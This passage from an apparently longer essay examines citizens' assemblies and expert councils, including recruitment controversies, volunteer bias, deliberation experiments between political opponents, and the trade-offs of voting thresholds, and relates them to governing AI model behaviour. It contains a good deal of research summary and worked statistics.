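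Opponents of abortion drew a much broader conclusion. The anti-abortion group SPUC argued that the audit was grounds for doubting the entire process (*“Unrepresentative sham” of a Citizen's Assembly throws abortion referendum into dispute*). Members of parliament shouted at each other about it (TheJournal.ie's *Dáil descends into row over Citizens' Assembly recruitment criticism*). But the assembly had voted on abortion in April 2017, nine months before the seven arrived, and Laffoy told reporters that the fault had nothing to do with that subject (The Irish Times' *Citizens’ Assembly chair has ‘full confidence’ in recruitment process*). Her critics could fairly answer that RED C had audited itself, and the Pro Life Campaign demanded a more complete review (The Irish Examiner's *Pro Life Campaign calls for full audit of Citizen's Assembly recruitment process*).

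The assembly went on to its final subject. It had a written recruitment method, so its staff could identify who had broken it, which members were affected and which votes were in doubt. Google had published no criteria for its council, so it could not have checked James's selection in the same way.

### Who did make a choice?

When a lottery picks the members, opponents can't blame anyone for that choice, but they can still blame the people who chose the experts, the question and the chair. In 2024 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research body, ran a citizens' jury on assisted dying. Its *Final evaluation report for assisted dying project* (2025) describes a jury of 30 members of the public, whom a separate organisation recruited by lottery, and two supporting bodies, an Advisory Board and a Content Group. Dignity in Dying, which campaigns to legalise assisted dying, objected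 in *Citizens’ jury set to increase understanding of public opinion on assisted dying* that the Content Group's only representative of the medical profession was a campaigner. The Nuffield Council replied that individual members of the group would have limited influence. The lottery had protected the jury from a dispute like the one over James, but a dispute still arose over the Content Group, whose members were appointed.

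Critics on the other side distrusted the whole arrangement. McDonagh, a columnist for the *Spectator*, argued that anyone could get the result they wanted from such a jury by picking the right people and questions. In *It must be MPs not a citizens assembly that makes the decision*, the Conservative MP Jack Rankin (2024) made a more specific complaint about a French assembly on the same subject. Its organisers had asked whether the existing framework for end-of-life care suited people's various situations or needed changes. Rankin called this a loaded question because few people think such care is adequate anywhere. His complaint is fair, because although a member could answer that care needed more money and that the law on assisted dying should stay as it was, a question about changes makes the present law look like part of the problem.

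Rankin also accused organisers of nudging members through their choice of evidence and experts. DemocracyNext's *Where are the citizens in the UK's debate on assisted dying?* replies that its observers saw the opposite in Paris and no sign of bias in the British jury. DemocracyNext promotes citizens' assemblies, so its testimony is unlikely to satisfy Rankin. Ireland broadcasts its assemblies' plenary sessions live, so sceptics can judge the speakers and the chair for themselves, though the facilitators who guide discussion at the members' tables are harder to judge.

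In Ireland, the prime minister appoints both the chair and the secretary of an assembly that the government has commissioned. *Gatekeepers or Guardians?* (Saintraint, 2026) contrasts this with the OECD's advice that a team at arm's length from the sponsor should run the process. Saintraint reports that some scholars worry that chairs shape the outcome by selecting the experts. Civil servants told her and a colleague that the state already trusts them to run its core institutions, so running an assembly should not be controversial. Ni Shuilleabhain, who chaired Ireland's assembly on biodiversity loss, argues in *Reflections from the Chair* (2026) that parliament steps back from decisions once it has set up an assembly, which keeps government departments from influencing it. But a sponsor that stays away from the meetings has still chosen the subject and the chair. An AI company that ran a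 flawless lottery would face the same complaint about its influence if its own staff wrote the question and briefed the members.

### The people who said no

At a response rate of 3%, 97 of every 100 people invited never enter the pool. Quotas can correct for their absence only on traits the organisers measure. Suppose half the population wants much stronger action on climate change, and 6% of them accept an invitation, compared with 2% of the other half. Three quarters of the volunteers will want stronger action. If opinion on the climate is unrelated to age and sex, quotas on age and sex will not change that proportion.

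Luxembourg's climate assembly of 2022 came out much like this. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Enough?*, compared its members with the population:

| | Assembly | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg nationality only | 53% | 53% |
| Master's degree | 40% | 30% |
| Upper secondary education at most | 36% | 46% |
| Very interested in politics | 43% | 24% |
| Satisfied with the government | 80% | 60% |
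| Put the environment before jobs and the economy | 77% | 49% at most |

Organisers can add quotas for political attitudes, though they seldom do. Men, well-educated people and frequent voters were over-represented among the 2,004 people who volunteered for a Swiss assembly in 2025. Its organisers balanced the members by political orientation and voting frequency as well as the usual traits. University of Zurich's *Composition* reports that this largely removed the imbalances, leaving slight shortages of less educated people and infrequent voters. An assembly on the behaviour of chatbots would probably attract people who already love or fear them, so its organisers would be wise to ask volunteers about AI before the draw and set quotas on the answers. Quotas cannot make the members fully representative, because people with little interest in politics who give up several weekends to discuss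 it are unusual within that group.

Paulis and colleagues tested whether the wider public cares how closely an assembly matches the population, while the Luxembourg assembly was still meeting. They randomly divided 2,250 residents into seven groups. Six groups each read one true comparison between the assembly and the population, and the seventh read none. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to accept the recommendations of such an assembly. No comparison made a statistically significant difference across the whole sample. People who read that the assembly matched the population on nationality averaged 6.3, against 6.2 for those who read no comparison.

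Differences appeared when the researchers separated people who had supported such assemblies in an earlier survey from those who had been neutral or opposed. Among the neutral and opposed, the match on nationality raised acceptance from 5.9 to 6.4. Supporters became less willing to accept the recommendations when they learned that less educated people were under-represented, or that admirers of the government or environmentalists were over-represented. The largest drop, almost a full point, was among highly educated people who read that less educated people were under-represented, so they were not objecting on behalf of their own group.

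The results among supporters and sceptics are tentative. Six comparisons in two groups make twelve tests, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% threshold would be 46%. The four significant results had p-values between 0.023 and 0.040, too weak to survive a strict correction for that many tests, although all four went in the direction the researchers had predicted. The study gives sponsors little reason to expect that advertising a balanced membership will win over the general public, but it suggests that an assembly with an unbalanced membership may lose some of its supporters.

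### Do assemblies predict how the public will vote?

If volunteers differ from everyone else, their recommendations may differ too. Webb (2025), in *Citizens’ Assemblies*, a report for the British think tank Policy Exchange, looked at 17 public votes in Ireland, several American states and two Canadian provinces that each followed an assembly on the same subject. Voters rejected the assembly's recommendation in ten of them (58%). The assembly was more progressive than the public in fifteen (88%), and by 25 percentage points on average.

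Webb's case is weakest where he suggests, in the subtitle, that assemblies may be less accurate than tossing a coin. A fair coin would be wrong ten or more times in 17 about 31% of the time, so ten failures can't show that assemblies are any worse. The political lean is much harder to explain as luck. If assemblies were equally likely to err in either direction, fifteen or more out of 17 would lean progressive only about once in 850 times. Both figures treat the votes as independent, which favours Webb's case because one assembly can lead to several votes.

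Glennon (2024), in *The future for citizens’ assemblies in Ireland*, gives the best reply. On abortion, 64% of the assembly voted for access without restriction, and 66% of voters then approved the constitutional change that allowed it. In 2024, 67% of voters rejected an amendment on the family and 73% rejected one on care, but the government had weakened the assembly's proposal on care before the vote. The assembly wanted to oblige the state to support care in the home and the wider community, whereas the amendment put to voters would have had the state "strive to support" care within families. Its defeat is therefore poor evidence of what voters thought of the assembly's proposal. In DemocracyNext's *What just happened in Ireland?*, the Irish academics Eoin O'Malley and David Farrell disagree about the lesson. O'Malley argues that the assembly was out of touch with the public, and Farrell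 that it did its job and the government largely ignored it.

Glennon's reply only partly answers the objection. The close match on abortion depends on comparing the assembly's vote on access with a referendum on the constitution. On the constitutional question, the assembly's winning margin was about 40 points wider than the public's. Nobody knows whether voters would have liked the stronger wording on care any better.

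Supporters of assemblies can also say that an assembly is meant to show what the public would think after hearing the evidence, which most voters haven't heard, rather than to make predictions. That is a fair description of the aim, but on its own it could excuse any gap between the assembly and the public, however large. Organisers can test it by surveying the members before the first session and comparing them with the population. Any gap on the first day comes from who turned up, so only a gap that opens later can come from the evidence and discussion. Farrell and colleagues found both kinds of gap in Ireland. Most members already favoured more liberal abortion law at the outset, and the assembly then moved further in that direction (The Living Library's *When Mini-Publics and Maxi-Publics Coincide*).

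## Discussion between opponents: what the experiments found

People seated by lottery have to work together even when their views offend one another. Since 2010, researchers in Belgium, Finland, Germany and the United States have put political opponents into small groups and measured how well they argued, how they felt about the other side afterwards, and whether their opinions changed. An assembly doesn't need a good result on all of these, because members who argue decently and stay to the end can vote on a recommendation even if they still disagree and dislike each other.

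### Two language groups in Belgium

Belgium's Dutch and French speakers have separate parties and media. Politicians limited contact between the two groups because they feared it would only increase hostility. In *Building bridges across political divides*, Caluwaerts and Deschouwer (2013) used a 2010 experiment to test whether this was true. At the time, talks on state reform had stalled and an early election was in sight.

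The researchers invited 90 people from a large survey panel, and 83 came. The researchers divided them into nine groups of about ten: three of Dutch speakers, three of French speakers, and three with both, for whom they provided interpreters. They also varied how the groups made decisions. Every group spent half a day discussing how its members saw the future of Belgium. Nobody received briefing papers, and the moderator did little more than open and close the discussion.

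Coders then scored the transcripts with the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists devised for parliamentary debates. For each of 1,664 contributions, they recorded whether there was an interruption and whether the speaker was respectful, had listened, appealed to abstract principles, or offered anything constructive. They also recorded how the speaker treated counter-arguments and justified demands. For instance, someone who demanded more powers for Flanders without giving a reason would score low on justification. A second coder rescored 81 contributions and agreed with the first on 78% to 100% of them, depending on the item.

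The decision rule strongly predicted the quality of a discussion. So did the group's composition, with mixed-language groups scoring higher than single-language groups under every rule. Perhaps people facing the other side have to explain themselves because they can't take agreement for granted. The interpreters may also have helped, since it is hard to talk over someone who is speaking through an interpreter. There were only three groups of each composition, so each combination of rule and composition was tested on just one or two groups, and a few unusually polite or rude people could have changed the scores.

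*Does Inter-group Deliberation Foster Inter-group Appreciation?* (Caluwaerts and Reuchamps, 2014) uses the same experiment to study how participants felt about the other language group. They rated that group from 0 to 10 before and after the discussion. The average rose from 6.61 to 7.56, and 55% of participants became more positive while 13% became more negative. Sitting in a mixed group added 0.82 points to the change. The quality of the discussion, whether judged by coders or participants, had no detectable effect, although the researchers concede that 83 people are too few to rule one out.

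About a third of the participants sat in mixed groups, so these figures imply a rise of very roughly 1.5 points in those groups and 0.7 in the single-language groups. Some of the warming therefore happened among people who had met nobody from the other side. The extra effect of meeting opponents is plausible but fragile, because it was significant only at the 10% level in a second analysis.

A much larger event the following year did not repeat the result. The G1000 Citizens' Summit brought together 704 people during the 541 days that Belgium took to form a government. They sat at 81 tables, 32 of them bilingual, and spent a day discussing social security, the distribution of wealth, and immigration. Participants' average rating of the other group was 7.26 before the event and 7.21 after. About as many became more positive (31.5%) as more negative (30.6%).

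Caluwaerts and Reuchamps write that people at the G1000's bilingual tables were less likely to turn more negative. But if the labels in their printed regression are right, people at single-language tables had about half the odds of turning more negative. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the G1000 can't count as evidence for or against bilingual tables.

### Do like-minded groups grow more extreme?

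The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has given the best-known reason against having the two sides meet separately to avoid a quarrel. His "law of group polarization" holds that a group that leans one way at the start usually ends up leaning further in the same direction.

He gives two causes. The first is the set of arguments that members hear. Suppose that each opponent of immigration knows three arguments against it and one in favour, and that no two people know the same ones. Eight opponents who share what they know will hear 24 arguments against and 8 in favour. A member who gives every argument equal weight arrives with two more against than in favour and leaves with 16 more. If four opponents instead meet four supporters, who each know three arguments in favour and one against, the group hears 16 on each side. The second cause is social comparison. People want their companions'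 approval, so they adopt the group's apparent view or a slightly stronger version of it.

Finnish political scientists tested discussion between people with opposing views in Turku in the spring of 2012. They surveyed a random sample of adults on immigration, gave each respondent a score from 0 (most opposed) to 14 (most favourable), and left out people near the middle. The 207 who took part joined 26 groups: ten of supporters only, five of opponents only, and eleven with four of each. Each group heard a short factual briefing and then talked for about three hours with a trained moderator. Another 369 people answered the surveys but did not join a group.

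Opponents in mixed groups shifted most, becoming more favourable, from 4.33 to 6.12. Opponents who met only one another also became more favourable, by 0.67 points, although Sunstein's law predicts that they would become more opposed. Supporters in mixed groups hardly changed, and those in like-minded groups became slightly more favourable.

Comparison with people who only answered surveys makes this result weaker evidence against Sunstein. Opponents who only answered surveys also became more favourable, by 0.49 points, so talking with like-minded people added less than 0.2 points. Supporters who only answered surveys moved 0.51 points towards the middle, while supporters in like-minded groups moved away from it, as Sunstein would expect. The solid finding is about mixed groups, where discussion moved opponents about 1.3 points more than surveys alone did.

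Fourteen of the 44 opponents in mixed groups ended on the favourable side of the scale, and no supporter moved to the unfavourable side. Participants may have felt that hostility to immigrants was unwelcome on a university campus, but the surveys were anonymous and nearly all of the fourteen still held their new view three weeks later.

Sunstein's prediction is more accurate when nobody moderates the discussion. Fang, Heuser and Stötzer (2025), in *How in-person conversations shape political polarization*, studied a nationwide programme of face-to-face meetings about divisive issues. Conversations between like-minded people made their views more extreme. Conversations between opponents did not bring their views closer together but did reduce dislike of the other side, apparently because the meetings were pleasant.

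Organised discussion can harden opinions too. In an online experiment, almost 300 Germans considered political rights for foreigners, and those who already took a negative view became more sceptical. Participants also showed a better command of the arguments, so careless thinking does not explain the hardening. Organisers also cannot easily predict whose opinions will harden. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) compared the Finnish participants whose views became more extreme with those whose views became more moderate, and found no difference in social background, thinking or emotional make-up.

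Separate meetings are therefore a risk for an assembly, but moderators and balanced material can probably reduce it. An organiser could let members who feel outnumbered talk among themselves for an hour before rejoining the others. Keeping the two sides apart throughout would give up the better-supported benefits of mixing.

### Republicans and Democrats in Dallas

The largest test of discussion between people who strongly dislike each other took place at a Dallas hotel in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on 526 registered voters from across the United States who spent a long weekend discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The event, "America in One Room", was a deliberative poll, in which participants give their opinions in confidential questionnaires before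 and after the discussions and never vote as a group. A control group of 844 answered the same questions at home.

Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The researchers classed 26 of these as extremely polarised. On each, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans the other, and most of each party leaned the same way as its extreme members. After the weekend, the parties' average positions were closer on 22 of the 26.

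Some of the changes were very large. Before the discussions, 79% of Republicans wanted undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States legally. Afterwards, 40% did. Among Democrats, support for a government-funded bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21%. The participants in Dallas moved left on immigration and right on the economy, although critics suspect that assemblies push people to the left.

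They also rated each party on a "feeling thermometer", where 0 is very cold and 100 very warm:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats' rating of Republicans | 19 | 33 |
| Republicans' rating of Democrats | 20 | 35 |
| Control group, Democrats' rating of Republicans | 22 | 21 |
| Control group, Republicans' rating of Democrats | 19 | 19 |

The participants with the most extreme opinions warmed most to the other party. Democrats who had chosen an end of the scale on at least 16 of the 26 proposals raised their rating of Republicans from 8 to 24. The matching group of Republicans raised their rating of Democrats from 5 to 29, but there were only ten of them. Both parties still felt distinctly cold towards each other afterwards, but they had worked together for a weekend, and all but three of the 526 participants stayed to the end.

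The changes of opinion faded. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, questioned the participants again ten months later and combined their answers into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but was back up to 4.01 by July 2020. Across all the issues, no clear difference from the control group remained. But participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote, and how they actually voted, about a year after the event.

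Fishkin and colleagues argue that fading doesn't matter for a public consultation, because its purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is a good answer for an assembly that votes on the last afternoon, but a weaker one when the sponsor takes a year to reply and wants members to defend recommendations that some of them may no longer support.

### Agreement that ends with the meeting

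People can agree to something in a group without changing their minds. Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025), in *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, gave 216 people in Karlsruhe, most of them students, ten points each, worth 50 cents apiece, to keep or give to a local refugee organisation. Each person decided alone, then discussed the choice with two others in an anonymous online chat and voted on an amount for the group, then decided alone again. Some groups were like-minded and others mixed. In some sessions the middle of the three votes set the amount, while in others all three had to agree or nothing was allocated.

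The researchers classed anyone who first kept more than six points as selfish. In all-selfish groups, members kept an average of 9.0 points when deciding alone, 7.2 in the group vote and 8.6 when deciding alone again. For selfish people in mixed groups, the averages were 8.8, 6.5 and 8.5. Groups of generous people also moved slightly towards the middle, though the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Sunstein's law predicts that both kinds of like-minded group would become more extreme.

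The return to the original amounts counts against two explanations. If participants had given an unusually extreme first answer by accident, their later answers would have stayed near the middle. If their companions had persuaded them, they would have given more in the final round. Jachimowicz and Puppe think that people followed a social norm of fairness when they decided as a group, even though the chat was anonymous. Fairness was the most common theme in the chats, which lasted about five minutes on average. Even when the middle vote was enough to settle the amount, 29 of 37 groups voted unanimously. But every group both talked and voted, so the experiment can't show how much of the moderation came from the talking.

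This effect can help a deliberative body a lot, because members who would each write a harsh rule alone may sign a mild one together. But their signatures would then be weak evidence of what they believe, and a sponsor who asks them individually a month later may get different answers.

### What a moderator adds

The face-to-face experiments differed in how much help they gave the participants:

| | Group size | Active moderator | Prepared information | Main result |
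|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2010 | About 10 | No | None | Feelings up 0.95 on a scale of 0 to 10 |
| Belgium, 2011 | 7 to 10 | Yes | Two experts introduced each topic | No average change in feelings |
| Finland, 2012 | About 8 | Yes | Basic facts | Opponents in mixed groups moved 1.8 points on a scale of 0 to 14 |
| Dallas, 2019 | About 13 | Yes | Vetted arguments for and against, and panels of experts | Feelings up 13 to 14 points on a scale of 0 to 100 |

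All four experiments used small groups and let participants record their opinions privately, but not all used moderators or briefings. Participants in the 2010 Belgian experiment had neither and still warmed to each other, so opponents can evidently hold a civil discussion for half a day without much supervision.

No experiment in the table varied only the moderator, so the size of a moderator's effect is unknown. In Turku, moderators read out rules about respecting others and giving reasons, and wrote each member's chosen theme on a board. They stepped in only when someone dominated, someone withdrew or the discussion stalled. In Dallas, they worked through the arguments on both sides of each proposal, asked for further arguments, and never called for a show of hands. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group.

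These habits act on Sunstein's two causes. Going through both lists of arguments stops one side from supplying them all, and avoiding a show of hands makes it harder to follow the crowd. Moderators also seem to make discussions more alike from table to table. Coders scored 5,152 contributions from six tables at the G1000 and found so little variation in quality that Caluwaerts and Reuchamps could not use the scores to explain anything. That consistency would be useful to an assembly with dozens of tables, because bullying at just one of them can lead to a complaint that reaches the newspapers.

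Information without discussion seems to change opinions little. Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier deliberative polls, people who received only the briefing hardly changed their opinions. In Turku, participants who learned more facts did not move significantly further towards the other side. A briefing may help mainly by ensuring that someone in the discussion raises each argument.

The effect of outside attention is harder to judge. Caluwaerts and Reuchamps suspect that the G1000 went worse than the 2010 experiment because journalists covered it heavily and politicians argued about it. But the Dallas event also attracted media coverage, and its participants still warmed considerably to their opponents. The difference may be partly because the Belgians at the G1000 already rated the other group above 7 out of 10, which left less room to improve than a rating of 20 out of 100. The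 Dallas participants also had more time and spent it on the issues that divided them.

### Could Google's council have done the same?

Bryson hoped to change James's mind by talking to her. The experiments give this hope some support, because opponents usually treated each other well and often parted on better terms. A council of eight is a good size for a discussion group, and Google could have hired a moderator and commissioned a briefing with arguments from both sides.

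Google could also have given the council members a joint task. Psychologists have found that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice most when people meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate on it and have an institution's support. In Dallas, the Republicans and Democrats in each group had to work together to agree on questions for the experts. Google's plan to have its council test a draft policy on face recognition would have served the same purpose, but Google withdrew its support nine days after announcing the council.

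The Finnish organisers never told participants who in their group was for or against immigration, and people who had met that morning could change their minds without anyone outside noticing. Google could not have given its members that freedom, because James had published her opinions for years and Floridi had publicly supported the campaign against her before the two could meet as members. James's allies could have accused her of surrendering if she had softened her view of transgender rights, and Floridi could have faced questions from the petitioners for coming to like her. Closed meetings and unattributed minutes would have reduced this pressure without removing it.

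The 2,400 employees who petitioned for one council member to leave would not have taken part in the council's discussions either. Caluwaerts and Reuchamps warn that warmer feelings among participants are unlikely to spread automatically to the rest of the population. The employees might have continued to demand that member's departure even if all eight council members got along well.

### The people who were not in the room

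Everyone in these experiments had agreed to attend, and the Finnish records show how much that can skew the sample. The organisers invited 183 opponents of immigration and 183 supporters from the volunteers. Of the opponents, 53% stayed away, compared with 34% of the supporters, and the absent opponents held stronger views than those who came. The experiment therefore measured discussion among the more moderate opponents. Organisers should check who stayed away before crediting the format for a calm discussion.

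The Belgian participants were unusual in other ways. In the 2010 experiment, 68% had a higher education, compared with 29% of Belgians, and the average participant began with mildly positive feelings towards the other language group. Such people may dislike the other side's policies, but few are likely to find its members intolerable.

Averages can also hide the members who matter most to an assembly's survival. If 55 members grow warmer toward their opponents and 13 grow colder, the average improves, but one of the 13 may walk out. Even the longest of these experiments lasted only a long weekend, which someone can endure by staying quiet. An assembly that meets over several months requires much more patience, and members have time between sessions to hear from friends who think they should not be there.

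None of these studies measured what Google's employees described, where one person has to defend their own equal standing to a colleague who rejects it. Dutch speakers did not have to defend theirs to French speakers. The Dallas discussions came closest, because the groups were debating whether to deport undocumented immigrants and many participants had relatives or acquaintances who were undocumented. But the organisers had recruited only registered voters, so no undocumented immigrants took part, and Republicans still became much more sympathetic to them. That suggests an assembly could spare the people most affected from arguing their own case to hostile members, by letting them give evidence or choose someone to speak for them. But they would then have no vote on rules that affect them more than anyone else.

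## Decision rules: when an objection becomes a veto

Members of an assembly or council may still disagree after deliberating, when they have to turn their views into a text. The decision rule determines how many objectors it takes to block a proposal. Under a simple majority, a proposal passes even if a third of the members object. Under unanimity, one objector can block it, so every member has a veto. Many bodies choose a supermajority, a threshold between these two.

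### What a higher threshold costs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule a rational person would choose before knowing what the group would vote on. That person faces two kinds of cost. External costs are what she suffers when the group decides against her. They fall as the threshold for approval rises, and reach zero under unanimity because nothing passes without her consent. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the threshold. The best rule has the lowest total cost, which may mean requiring a large supermajority for a constitution but letting any one person decide something as minor as the office coffee.

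Agreement gets much harder to reach as a decision rule approaches unanimity, because each member has a vote that nobody else can supply and can demand concessions for it. *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025) quotes Buchanan and Tullock's warning that voters' rewards would be "directly proportionate to their stubbornness and apparent unreasonableness". A member with mild doubts has a reason to present them as deep ones, and her colleagues can't easily tell the difference.

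Unanimity is hard to reach even when nobody bargains. Suppose a council has twelve members, each with an independent 90% chance of accepting a proposal. All twelve accept it with probability 0.9^12, or 28%. A ten-of-twelve rule also passes proposals with one objector (38%) or two (23%), for a total of 89%.

| Votes needed | Objectors needed to block | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 6 | Over 99.9% |
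| 9 of 12 | 4 | 97% |
| 10 of 12 | 3 | 89% |
| 11 of 12 | 2 | 66% |
| 12 of 12 | 1 | 28% |

Larger bodies are much less likely to reach unanimity. With 99 members, as in Ireland's assembly, the chance that all accept is about 3 in 100,000. Under an 80% threshold, the same proposal would still pass more than 99% of the time.

The case for unanimity therefore depends on how much an overruled member loses. If each supporter of a successful proposal gains one unit, the ten-of-twelve rule gives supporters an average of 6.4 more units per proposal than unanimity does (0.377 × 11 + 0.230 × 10), and it overrules an average of 0.84 members. Unanimity does better only if an overruled member loses more than about 7.7 times what a supporter gains. A vote on whether a model may treat a transgender member's identity as a delusion might cause her that much loss if she is overruled, while a member who finds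 a chatbot's jokes tiresome doesn't lose that much. The calculation assumes that one person's loss can be set against another's gain, which a member with a religious objection could well reject.

### When objectors vote together

People's objections are rarely independent. If all twelve members always reacted the same way, every threshold would pass the proposal 90% of the time, and the choice of rule would make no difference.

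It is more realistic to assume that members vote in blocs. Suppose the twelve members form four blocs of three, and each bloc votes together with a 90% chance of accepting. Unanimity now succeeds 66% of the time (0.9^4), up from 28%. The ten-of-twelve rule also succeeds 66% of the time, down from 89%, because one bloc's refusal removes three votes. Each bloc therefore has a veto, even though no single member does. Lowering the threshold to nine would remove those vetoes and raise the chance of passing to 95%.

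A sponsor choosing a threshold needs to know the size of the largest group likely to vote together. This is easy to estimate for a council whose members answer to the organisations that nominated them, but harder for an assembly chosen by lottery, whose members arrive without instructions but may still divide by religion or party. Some projects that write collective constitutions avoid the problem by scoring each statement on its support within every opinion group, a method known as group-aware consensus.

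Objections can also cluster by subject. Suppose that everyone accepts half of the proposals, and that each member independently has an 80% chance of accepting each of the others. The average chance of acceptance is still 90%. Under unanimity, 53% of all proposals now pass, nearly twice as many as before, but only 7% of the contested ones do, compared with 56% under a ten-of-twelve rule. A council that unanimously approves half of its agenda may therefore have approved only the proposals that nobody disputed.

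### Why discussion makes the rule matter less

These calculations treat each member's opinion as fixed, but members talk before they vote. Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv tested the effect of talking in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011). A computer secretly chose one of two jars, one with mostly red balls and the other with mostly blue. Each participant saw one ball from the jar, and the group then voted on which jar it was. Groups decided by simple majority, two thirds or unanimity, and only some could chat freely before voting.

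The three rules produced clearly different results without the chat, but with it the differences shrank and groups chose better under every rule. Goeree and Yariv also paid some participants to prefer different outcomes, which in theory should have led them to lie about their draws, but most told the truth.

A smaller example shows why talk has this effect. A box holds ten balls, seven of one colour and three of another, and is equally likely to be mostly red or mostly blue. Five people each draw a ball and put it back. If each votes for the colour she drew, all five agree only 17% of the time (0.7^5 + 0.3^5), so a vote that requires unanimity usually fails. Suppose instead that four drew red, one drew blue, and they tell each other what they drew before voting. All of them, including the one who drew blue, can work out that the box is 93% likely to be mostly red. They all vote red, so any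 voting threshold gives the same answer.

In *The Value of Consensus*, Puca, Saral and Sepe (2023) ran this five-person game with 485 participants in Rome to test the effect of charging for discussion. Every member earned 100 points for a correct group decision and nothing for a wrong one. Some groups could chat for free, while others paid 20 or 60 points per member per minute. The researchers compared majority rule with two kinds of unanimity. Under veto unanimity, the group needed all five votes to choose the red box, and otherwise its answer was blue. Under consensus unanimity, it needed all five votes for either box, and otherwise it made no decision and earned one point.

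The table shows the groups in which every member drew one ball. A "best choice" is the one that all the draws together supported.

| | Majority | Veto unanimity | Consensus unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked when talk was free | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Talked at the highest price | 53% | 7% | 100% |
| Made the best choice when talk was free | 96% | 86% | 94% |
| Made the best choice at the highest price | 87% | 71% | 82% |

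Charging for the chat has different effects under each rule because the rules give people different reasons to talk. A majority vote already combines most of what the members know, so they may see little point in paying to chat. A consensus group that votes without talking will probably end up with nothing. But part of the difference comes from the experiment's design, which let one member open the chat under consensus but required three under majority rule and all five under veto unanimity.

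When talk was most costly, consensus groups failed to decide 16% of the time. When they did decide, they made the best choice in 97% of cases, ten percentage points more than majority groups. This comparison may overstate the advantage of consensus because it leaves out the groups that failed to decide, which may well have had the hardest draws. Counting those failures as mistakes, Puca and colleagues found no significant difference between majority and consensus groups when talk was costly.

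A real assembly has to pay for hotels and interpreters, and its members give up their weekends, so its decision rule will matter more than experiments with free chat suggest. A body that advises on an existing model is also closer to veto unanimity than to consensus unanimity, because the model will keep answering users and the company's current rule stays in force if the members don't agree. Requiring unanimity therefore lets any member who likes that rule keep it by objecting to a change, while members who dislike it have no equivalent veto.

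### When members answer for their votes

Unanimity performed best in an experiment about people who care how their own vote looks. In *A rationale for unanimity in committees*, Breitmoser and Valasek (2017) put 186 people in Berlin into committees of three. Each member received a clue that was right 60% of the time, sent the others a message saying "red" or "blue", and then voted. Each member earned 35 or 40 cents if the committee chose correctly. Anyone who voted red earned another 10 or 15 cents, whatever the committee decided.

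Under majority rule, the bonus gives committee members a reason to cheat. A member can report a blue clue to persuade her colleagues to vote blue, then vote red herself and collect both payments. Between 20% and 26% of participants fitted this pattern under majority rule. Under unanimity, the estimate was zero, because blue could win only if everyone gave up the bonus. When blue was the right choice, unanimous committees picked it 83% of the time and majority committees about 60%. When red was right, committees did equally well under both rules.

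*Strategic communication in committees with expressive payoffs* (Breitmoser and Valasek, 2024) applies the result to committees whose members are accountable for their individual votes. A council member who answers to a church or a campaign group might want a compromise to pass but also want her supporters to see her vote against it. Under majority rule she can have both, unless so many colleagues do the same that the compromise fails. A unanimity rule forces her to choose, because her vote alone would block the compromise. A secret ballot would also remove the temptation to vote against one she wants, without giving anyone a veto.

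All these experiments have a serious limitation as a guide to setting values, which is that their question had a correct answer. The box had a colour, and a participant who learned more about it had a reason to change her vote. Two people can agree on every fact about sexually explicit stories and still disagree about whether a model should write them. Discussion will shrink the gap between decision rules when members disagree because they have different information, but there is much less reason to expect this when they want different things.

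### Who wants a high threshold?

Hoffer and Niederjohn let groups choose their own voting threshold. Each of the seventeen five-person groups had to agree on a point on a grid, and each member lost money according to how far the point was from her personal target. Before each of nine rounds, the group decided how many votes a proposal would need, from one to five. Members knew how much they would lose for distance from their target and how much the group would pay to collect each vote, but they did not yet know anyone's target.

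Participants' choices followed Buchanan and Tullock's predictions fairly closely. When distance was cheap and votes cost $2 each, they wanted to require an average of 2.2 votes out of five. When distance cost five times as much and votes cost 50 cents, they wanted 3.7. No group chose unanimity. Groups with lower thresholds also earned more, partly because every extra vote cost money.

In politics, people usually know which side they will be on. In *Mini-Publics in Deeply Divided Societies*, Germann, Mueller and Pow report a survey experiment in Belgium in which respondents judged imaginary assemblies with randomly varied features. The Dutch-speaking Flemish majority and the French-speaking minority agreed on most of the nine features, but not on those that determine who wins. The Flemish preferred seats in proportion to population and decisions by simple majority. French speakers preferred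 equal numbers of seats for each group and qualified majorities (thresholds above one half).

Each side favoured the rule that would help it. A sponsor should therefore settle the threshold before members know which proposals are coming, because afterwards they will judge any threshold by its effect on those proposals. Even that is too late for lasting divisions like Belgium's, where Germann and colleagues conclude that the two groups would first need to compromise on seats and thresholds. Otherwise one of them will probably regard the assembly as rigged before it meets.

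### Supermajorities in assemblies

Ireland's assembly decided by simple majority. The newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian organisation that designs citizens' juries, usually asks for 80% support before a recommendation enters the final report. At that threshold, eleven members of a jury of 50 can block a recommendation, but not the whole report, because the jury votes on each recommendation separately.

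An 80% rule gives a sponsor good reason to take the surviving recommendations seriously, because they are hard to dismiss as one faction's work. But it also removes some recommendations with wide support. In the Irish assembly, 64% voted for access to abortion without restriction. A two-thirds rule would have blocked that proposal and left the existing near-total ban as the default.

The sponsor can also set a higher threshold for a vote held after the assembly has finished. In 2004, British Columbia's citizens' assembly recommended a new electoral system by 146 votes to 7. The provincial government put the recommendation to a referendum and required 60% approval. Almost 58% of voters said yes in 2005, so the about 42% who voted no were able to veto the change. The politicians who set the threshold had been elected under the system it protected.

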